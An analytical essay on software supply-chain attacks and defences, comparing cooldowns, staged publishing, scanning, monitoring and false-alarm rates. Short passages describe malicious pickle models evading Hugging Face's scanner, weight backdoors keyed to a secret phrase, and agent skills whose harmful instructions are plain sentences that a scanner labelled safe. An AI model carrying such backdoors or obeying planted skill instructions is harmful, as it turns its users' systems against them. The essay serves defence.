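In a November 2025 post, *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*, security engineer William Woodruff looked at ten supply-chain attacks. In eight of them, the malicious version was available for less than a week. A 14-day wait would have avoided every attack except XZ Utils. The table below compares XZ Utils with five attacks from 2026.

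| Release | Time until removal or public warning | Would a seven-day wait have avoided it? |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | About 40 minutes | Yes |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | 1 hour 44 minutes | Yes |
| axios, March 2026 | About 3 hours | Yes |
| Telnyx, March 2026 | 3 hours 42 minutes | Yes |
| XZ Utils, February 2024 | 34 days | No |
| DevGating, autumn 2026 | At least 16 days | No |

Most of the attacks that a cooldown would have avoided ended within hours, so even a one-day wait would have been enough for the four in this table. But lists like these overstate the benefit, because they include only attacks that somebody found. A package that stays harmless for two years and then attacks a single company may never appear on such a list.

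Scanners examine new releases without waiting for someone to install them, and they flagged the malicious jscrambler release after six minutes and the Tensorlake one after 11. When scanners miss an attack, people with a cooldown depend partly on people without one to discover it. A crash on a user's computer exposed the malicious LiteLLM releases in March, and Andres Freund found the XZ backdoor because he was already running it. If everyone waited a week to install new versions, such attacks might not come to light until the eighth day.

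The people who handle reports also need time. After an attacker published a malicious version of Telnyx's Python library for its phone and messaging service, 1 hour and 45 minutes passed before the first report and another 1 hour and 57 minutes before quarantine (PyPI, 2026). The second wait was long even though PyPI can automatically quarantine a package once enough trusted reporters have flagged it. Projects that always install the latest version leave almost no time for this process, which is one reason PyPI recommended cooldowns in the same report.

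A cooldown can also delay security fixes, leaving users with a known flaw for longer. Tools can reduce this problem by exempting security updates. GitHub's Dependabot, which opens pull requests to update dependencies, applies its cooldown only to routine updates. The exemption works if the project has published a warning about the flaw. If a maintainer fixes the flaw quietly in an ordinary release, the cooldown delays that fix too.

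The hardest objection to answer is that a patient attacker can outlast the wait. A cooldown makes this harder in one respect, because the waiting period restarts with each version. Under a seven-day rule, the age of bigmathutils's harmless first version would not have helped the second one pass. The attacker would have had to leave the malicious version on npm for a week, where scanners could examine it. But DevGating's operator could change the final instructions on an outside server without publishing anything, so the waiting period would not restart. It also would not restart for any old package whose harmful code stays inactive until it receives a signal, as the file in typo-crypto did.

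Many package tools added cooldowns in 2025. Dependabot introduced its setting in July, and pnpm, an alternative to npm's own installer, followed in September. Yarn and Bun, two other JavaScript tools, had similar settings by October. A cooldown has to be active on every machine that installs packages, including developers' laptops. TechRadar's *Mini Shai-Hulud hackers publish over 600 compromised npm packages* lists OpenAI among the companies that confirmed exposure to the Shai-Hulud campaign. Malware in TanStack's packages reached the computers of two OpenAI employees. A cooldown on those computers would have prevented this, as long as npm removed the malicious versions before the cooldown ended.

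### Staged publishing

The wait can also come before publication. In late 2025, GitHub, which owns npm, announced staged publishing, which holds back a new version until a maintainer approves it with a second proof of identity, such as a code from another device. A thief who has only a publishing token could then submit a malicious version but not release it.

Requiring maintainers to approve new versions before release would be most useful against attacks like the one on TanStack. A request to approve 84 new versions would have warned them before anyone could install the packages. Approval would also give maintainers a chance to notice a harmless trial release, which a malware scanner would pass.

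Staged publishing would not stop attacks like MALFEX or bigmathutils, where the attacker controlled the package and could approve every version. An honest maintainer can also approve a bad release. The Tiledesk maintainer, for example, didn't know that his source had changed and would probably have approved the release.

### Scanning model files

Model hubs have a similar problem with files that can run code. Developers often save models in the pickle format, which DevGating's mailreader also misused. Hugging Face scans uploaded files for known malware and uses a tool called Picklescan to list the functions that a pickle file would call when opened. If a file of weights calls a function that starts other programs, the hub shows a warning.

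This works only if the list of suspicious functions is complete and the scanner can parse every file that Python can open. In February 2025, ReversingLabs found two malicious models on Hugging Face that had passed without a warning. Their creators had compressed them in an unusual way and left the pickle data broken partway through. Picklescan failed to analyse the files properly, but Python would have run the malicious code before reaching the broken part.

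Developers can avoid this risk by using Safetensors, a format that stores only a model's weights and a description of them. A repository that uses it can still include separate code for the model to run, so users have to check that too. A safer format also doesn't help with a backdoor in the weights themselves. If a model has been trained to give a harmful answer to a secret phrase, a scanner looking for dangerous functions would find none.

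Agent "skills", another kind of file to scan, are packages of instructions, sometimes with code, that tell an AI agent how to do a task. In November 2026 Checkmarx warned in its *Research Resources* that Nvidia's scanner SkillSpector could label a malicious skill "Safe". Skills are harder to scan than ordinary code in one respect, because a harmful instruction can be a plain sentence that calls no function.

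## How much warning have early signs given, and how often would an alarm be right?

In the attacks described so far, the first visible sign came anywhere from a few minutes to about a year before the harmful release. This interval is the lead time:

$$\text{lead time} = \text{time of harmful release} - \text{time of first precursor someone could have seen}$$

A defender can't use all of it. Somebody has to notice the precursor, work out what it means and shut the intruder out. What remains is the usable lead time:

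$$\text{usable lead time} = \text{lead time} - (\text{time to notice} + \text{time to investigate} + \text{time to contain})$$

If the result is negative, the harmful release goes out before the defender has finished.

The table measures warning time from the first event that might have looked odd to someone who could see it. Choosing that event takes some judgement. The XZ attacker's first patch came 28 months before the backdoor, but it was a settings file for text editors, and nobody could have taken it for a warning. For LiteLLM, the measurement starts with the workflow runs of 10 October 2026. The master key had been exposed since May, but an exposed key is a weakness that may never attract an intruder.

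The last column assumes that the whole response takes one day, but real responses have been both faster and slower. Coinbase, warned by an outside researcher, deleted its workflow 87 minutes after the workflow leaked a token, while Aqua took a few days to replace Trivy's credentials.

| Attack | First precursor | Harmful release | Lead time | Usable lead time with a one-day response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
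| SolarWinds | Test injection on the build server, 12 September 2019 | Backdoored Orion library, dated 24 March 2020 | 194 days | 193 days |
| XZ Utils | Request to switch off a mechanism during outside tests, July 2023 | Version 5.6.0, 24 February 2024 | About 7 months | About 7 months |
| axios, counting from typo-crypto | Malicious file in typo-crypto, March 2025 | 31 March 2026 | About 12 months | About 12 months, on paper |
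| axios, counting from plain-crypto-js | Clean first version, 30 March 2026 | 31 March 2026 | About 18 hours | None |
| tj-actions | Pull request that took the SpotBugs token, 6 December 2024 | 14 March 2025 | 98 days | 97 days |
| Trivy | Token theft, disclosed 1 March 2026 | 19 March 2026 | At least 18 days | At least 17 days |
| LiteLLM, October | Unrequested workflow runs, 10 October 2026 | 21 October 2026 | About 10½ days | About 9½ days |
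| TanStack | Altered files in the build cache, 11 May 2026 | The same day | About 8 hours | None |
| GHAPPIER | Edit to the event that starts the release workflow, 9 September 2026 | The same day | Between 14 and 105 minutes | None |

No lead time in the table falls between 18 hours and ten days. If the response took a week instead of a day, every attack with a positive figure would still have one, so in those cases speed mattered much less than whether anyone noticed. TanStack, with a shorter lead time, would have had to finish its response within eight hours. GHAPPIER's lead time was at most 105 minutes, the total time the attacker used the maintainer's account, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A small project could realistically respond that fast only with an automatic block.

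### Who could have used the time?

Early signs were often visible to the maintainers of one project when those of another needed the warning. The SpotBugs maintainers had 98 days to cancel a stolen token, while the tj-actions maintainers had less than three days between the leak of their own token and the attack on their users.

The year between typo-crypto and axios was even less useful as a warning. If someone had found the malicious file in March 2025, npm would have removed an obscure package, and nothing in it pointed to axios. The same group attacked debug and chalk in the meantime, so the warning before its next major attack was about six months. OSV's entry for typo-crypto, *MAL-2026-3400* (2026), dates from 8 May 2026, 38 days after the axios attack.

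The other axios precursor was more specific. StepSecurity (2026) reports that the account behind plain-crypto-js first published it at 05:57 UTC on 30 March as a clean copy of crypto-js, a genuine encryption library. StepSecurity thinks the clean version was meant to keep scanners from treating the package as brand new. That seems more likely than a test of whether anyone would react, since 18 hours is a short time to wait. The package's name could have raised suspicion because it imitated a well-known one, but axios's maintainers had no reason to know the package existed.

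| Attack | Who could have seen the precursor | Did anyone notice, and what did they do before the release? |
|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | The company's build and security staff | Nobody is known to have noticed |
| XZ Utils | Anyone who read the public request | People saw it, but it looked like a compatibility fix |
| axios (typo-crypto) | Anyone scanning npm | No public warning until after the attack |
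| axios (plain-crypto-js) | Anyone scanning new npm packages | No known warning about the clean version |
| tj-actions | The SpotBugs maintainers | Apparently not, and the token still worked in March |
| Trivy | Aqua | Yes. Aqua disclosed the theft and replaced credentials, but not all at once |
| LiteLLM, October | LiteLLM | No known response to the runs. The team had noticed the exposed key in May but did not revoke it |
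| TanStack | TanStack's maintainers | Nobody is known to have noticed |
| GHAPPIER | The maintainer, and anyone watching the repository | Nobody is known to have noticed |

### Where the warnings were lost

Some signs never appeared in a log that a defender could have checked. For example, Gil and colleagues found that moved version tags were missing from GitHub's audit log on the free plan. Better logging fixes this problem if the records last long enough and the intruder can't delete every copy.

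More often, a record existed but nobody looked at it. The XZ attacker's changes were public, and some record of LiteLLM's 10 October runs survived the intruder's deletions. More logging would have added little in either case. An alert might have helped if it had reached someone who knew what was normal for the project.

The Trivy and LiteLLM teams both already knew that their credentials were at risk but failed to finish dealing with the problem, so better detection alone would not have helped.

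The rotation probably failed because Aqua did not cancel all the credentials at the same moment. Aqua said the rotation "was not atomic" in a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026). Suppose a thief holds token A, which can read a project's stored secrets. The defender cancels token B and stores its replacement among those secrets, and the thief uses A to read the replacement. When the defender cancels A, the thief still has a working token, but the defender believes the rotation is complete. Aqua said only that the attacker could have done this, but it would explain the access that survived until 19 March.

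It is safer to cancel all the credentials before issuing any replacements. But this stops the pipeline until the replacements are in place, which is presumably why teams are tempted to replace credentials one at a time.

LiteLLM's failure was simpler, since nobody revoked the master key at all. The company later called the attack a strong illustration of "the risks associated with failing to rotate a potentially exposed key", as The Vanguard USA reports. LiteLLM had made a similar mistake with an ordinary bug a month earlier. According to the company, someone filed a ticket about growing memory use three days before a stable release, but the fix only went into a later version, and a customer's systems repeatedly ran out of memory. In both cases the company had the warning it needed but no step for checking that the work was finished.

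Such a check can be simple for credentials. The team tries the old key and closes the item only when the service rejects it. Kevin Beaumont ran much the same test in August and found old credentials still working.

The same failure can help a different attacker. In October 2026 the GhostAction campaign added credential-stealing workflows to many repositories, and Socket published a warning about it. The next campaign, which Aikido calls wfx-loot, began on 10 November. Aikido thinks different groups ran the two campaigns. Help Net Security reports that accounts hit in October were significantly more likely to be hit in November, and that in more than 100 repositories the new attacker put its code inside GhostAction's workflow files. The overlap between accounts might partly reflect tokens stolen from the same infected computers, but the owners of those repositories had about a month to remove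 GhostAction's files and had not done so.

### How many alarms would be false?

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if intrusions are rare enough. Suppose a company's pipelines complete 600,000 workflow runs a year and an intruder is behind one of them. A monitor flags 90% of intrusions and wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary runs. The share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{\text{true alarms}}{\text{true alarms} + \text{false alarms}} = \frac{0.9 \times 1}{0.9 \times 1 + 0.001 \times 599{,}999} \approx 0.0015$$

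About 600 alarms a year would be false, and 0.15% of all alarms would be right. This assumes one intrusion a year, which is high for many companies. If an intrusion happened once in ten years, the share of alarms that were right would fall to 0.015%.

The company would have time to check these alarms. There would be fewer than two a day, and at half an hour each they would take about 300 hours a year. Checking them would save time on average if catching the intrusion avoided more than about 330 hours of cleanup. But this assumes that the reviewer recognises the real alarm. By then they would have dismissed hundreds of false ones, probably with less care each month.

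Requiring a second warning before anyone investigates would, in theory, greatly reduce false alarms. If two signals are equally accurate and independent, both wrongly flag the same ordinary run only once in a million runs. That leaves 0.6 false alarms a year, and about 57% of the alarms would be right. However, detection falls to 81% because both signals must catch the intrusion.

The table compares this with less ideal arrangements. The figures in the last three rows are invented to show the effect of each arrangement.

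| Arrangement | Chance of catching the intrusion | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 90% | 600 | 0.15% |
| Two independent signals | 81% | 0.6 | 57% |
| Two signals, where a tenth of the first one's false alarms also set off the second | 81% | 60 | 1.3% |
| One signal, then a question to the person named on the run | 90% | 6 | 13% |
| One signal on the 2,000 runs that publish releases | 90%, if the intruder uses one of them | 2 | 31% |

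The third row is the most realistic for two automated signals, because their false alarms can share a cause. When a developer adds a new build tool, the workflow file changes, an unfamiliar program runs and the runner contacts an unfamiliar server. Three detectors may then raise alarms about the same harmless decision. Even a modest overlap in false alarms removes most of the benefit of the second signal.

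Two detectors can also miss the same intrusion for the same reason. The thief at SpotBugs stored the stolen secrets on GitHub itself, so a second network monitor would probably have missed the theft too.

Asking the person named on the run is a better second signal because their memory doesn't depend on the build tools. The fourth row assumes that they always disown an intruder's run and forget 1% of their own. The company has to ask them outside GitHub, because a thief who controls their account could answer for them there. Asking would take 600 short conversations a year, though the company could spread these across all its engineers.

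The share is higher in the last row because far fewer runs are monitored. But a release run can publish within about a minute, as LiteLLM's did, so an alarm during the run gives almost no lead time unless the system also holds back the release. Monitoring earlier activity gives more warning, but there is much more activity to sort through.

Registries face the same problem on a larger scale. PyPI receives about 700 to 800 new projects a day. The language-model scanner that Zahan and colleagues tested on npm wrongly flagged about 0.7% of harmless packages. At that rate, it would flag around five harmless new PyPI projects a day, not counting updates to existing projects. The older PyPI scanners with a 15% error rate would flag more than 100.

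### How many signs lead nowhere?

The lead-time table includes only attacks that happened, and investigators usually found the precursors by working backwards from the attack. The table can therefore show that attacks often have precursors, but not how often a precursor leads to an attack, which is what a defender who sees an odd workflow run needs to know. The table also over-represents attacks that left enough evidence to be reconstructed, which may make precursors look more common before attacks than they are.

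Retelling can also make a link seem firmer than it is. The title of Codekeeper's *North Korea Used Obscure npm Package as a Dress Rehearsal* states as fact a link that Amazon's report called only likely. If the group had never attacked a popular package, typo-crypto would probably have remained one of many forgotten packages on npm.

Reports on the wfx-loot campaign provide a rare count of what followed a large number of precursors. After the test pull requests, the attacker tried to run a credential stealer where the stolen token's permissions and the project's settings allowed it. Help Net Security reports tests in 61,764 repositories and stealer runs in more than 1,800. Cybernews' *Large-scale attack pushes secret-stealing malware to 65K+ GitHub repos* gives slightly later figures of about 66,500 tests and 1,970 confirmed thefts. Stealer runs in the first report and confirmed thefts in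 the second each come to about 3% of tests.

Of the more than 60,000 repositories tested, only one led to a release likely to harm the people who installed it. That release was a package on Packagist, the main PHP registry. The payload also reached a module for the Go programming language, but only in a workflow file, which Go never runs when it builds the software.

These proportions could be too low because the campaign was still running when the researchers counted, and they couldn't see what happened in private repositories. A group more interested in publishing malware might have used the same access to do so, since at least 50 of the compromised users appeared to publish packages.

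How often an alarm is right therefore depends on what it is taken to mean. StepSecurity, quoted by Cybernews, said of the pull requests that "if you see one, the account that opened it is compromised". Almost every alarm about them would have been right as a sign of a compromised account, but almost always wrong as a prediction of a malicious package release. An owner can justify cancelling a stolen token without predicting a release, because cancelling it takes little effort and the theft is harmful whatever the thief does next.

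A more ambiguous sign justifies only a more limited response. One unexplained run might be reason to message the engineer who supposedly started it, but few companies would halt all their releases over a 0.15% chance of an intrusion.

### Has anyone caught a precursor and stopped an attack?

A prospective study would answer this better than any list of past attacks. Researchers would choose the warning signs in advance, watch many projects for a year or more, and record every alarm and what followed. Ideally, some projects would act on the alarms while comparable ones carried on as usual. In the studies described above, by contrast, Tan and colleagues staged attacks and examined the logs afterwards, Gonzalez and colleagues searched past commits, and the tests of package scanners used files that were already labelled.

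Red-team exercises, in which friendly experts attack an organisation to test its defences, could also measure detection if the defenders did not know about the exercise and someone recorded when they noticed each step. The PyTorch research was not such a test, so it provides little evidence of how soon a monitor would have caught a criminal who used the same route.

Documented cases in which someone caught a precursor and clearly prevented a harmful release are scarce. The nearest examples each leave room for doubt.

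When GitGuardian discovered the theft of FastUUID's PyPI token in September 2025, it also said that nine npm packages and 15 PyPI packages were "at risk of compromise in the next hours or days", according to SecurityWeek. This was a good early warning because the people at risk heard about the theft while they could still cancel their tokens. But it was a forecast, and even if no attacker poisoned any of the 24 packages, that wouldn't show that the warning prevented an attack, because the thieves might only have wanted to sell or use the credentials.

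*Anatomy of a GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack Targeting MCP Repos*, a maintainer's own account on wshoffner.dev, describes a suspicious pull request to Charlotte, a tool that lets AI models control a web browser. The pull request added a 28-line workflow, supposedly to validate "skill metadata", and its description quoted the project's own documentation. The maintainer evidently became suspicious before accepting it, and says he traced related activity to more than 250 repositories and at least 64 fake accounts. His evidence that this was preparation for an attack is his interpretation of the pattern, and a company using fake accounts to promote its product might produce a very similar one.

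The Coinbase case is stronger, because the company was certainly attacked. The outside researcher's warning seems to have protected Coinbase, but it would have helped the other users of tj-actions only if someone had also cut off the attackers' access to that project.

Prevented attacks are also less likely to become public than successful ones. If an engineer notices a strange pipeline run and quickly revokes a token, there may be no victim and nothing to announce. The engineer might never learn what the intruder had planned. The shortage of documented cases of prevention is therefore only weak evidence that early detection fails, but it also means there is little direct evidence that it works.

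### Should a team pay for monitoring or prevention first?

Prevention can work even when nobody detects the intrusion. If the SpotBugs token had expired after a day, it would have been useless in March 2025, and nobody would have had to notice the theft, pick one real alarm out of several hundred, or guess what the intruder wanted.

Removing long-lived credentials would have blocked the attackers' route at tj-actions and in LiteLLM's October incident, and probably at Trivy. It might also have stopped the axios attack. Datadog Security Labs, the research team of a monitoring software vendor, found that the project had released axios 1.14.0 through trusted publishing, but the attacker was still able to publish directly from a compromised account. A team gets the full benefit of trusted publishing only after it disables the other ways to publish.

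Prevention can also close a route before any intruder finds it. In December 2025 Adnan Khan, one of the PyTorch researchers, reported a path into Angular, Google's framework for web applications. *Turning Almost Nothing into a Supply Chain Compromise of Angular*, which he published as adnanthekhan, describes how he began with a flaw in a less important repository and used a build cache to reach the main one. Google fixed the problem, which required neither an alarm nor lead time. However, Khan says that part of the challenge was convincing Google that his chain of small steps was viable. A company may have thousands of minor flaws, and picking out the ones that matter can be as hard as picking out the right alarm.

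The case for monitoring is that prevention can fail or someone can switch it off. LiteLLM relaxed its own approval rule, the XZ project willingly gave its attacker access, and the SolarWinds intruders already controlled the build server.

The wfx-loot attacker went further and used a preventive measure as a way to regain access. Many companies avoid storing cloud passwords by telling the cloud provider to trust a particular workflow, which then receives short-lived credentials. Help Net Security reports that the attacker added such a trust arrangement to victims' Azure accounts and changed AWS settings to accept any AWS account. Both changes remain after every secret is replaced. A victim with no long-lived credentials could still be open to the attacker, so somebody has to look for the altered settings.

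This evidence suggests that prevention should usually take priority over monitoring on the path to a release. Prevention would probably have helped in about half of the attacks in the table, without anyone having to interpret an ambiguous sign. In several of the attacks there was enough time for monitoring to help, but only if someone had noticed the warning event. In most cases nobody did, and at Trivy, Aqua noticed it but that was not enough.

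Some monitoring is easy enough to add immediately, especially fixed rules that raise an alert when someone changes the settings that prevention depends on, including which workflows the cloud provider trusts. If those settings change 200 times a year and an intruder makes one of the changes, 0.5% of the alerts will be right. That share is still low, but the people responsible for the settings can usually say at once whether they made the change.
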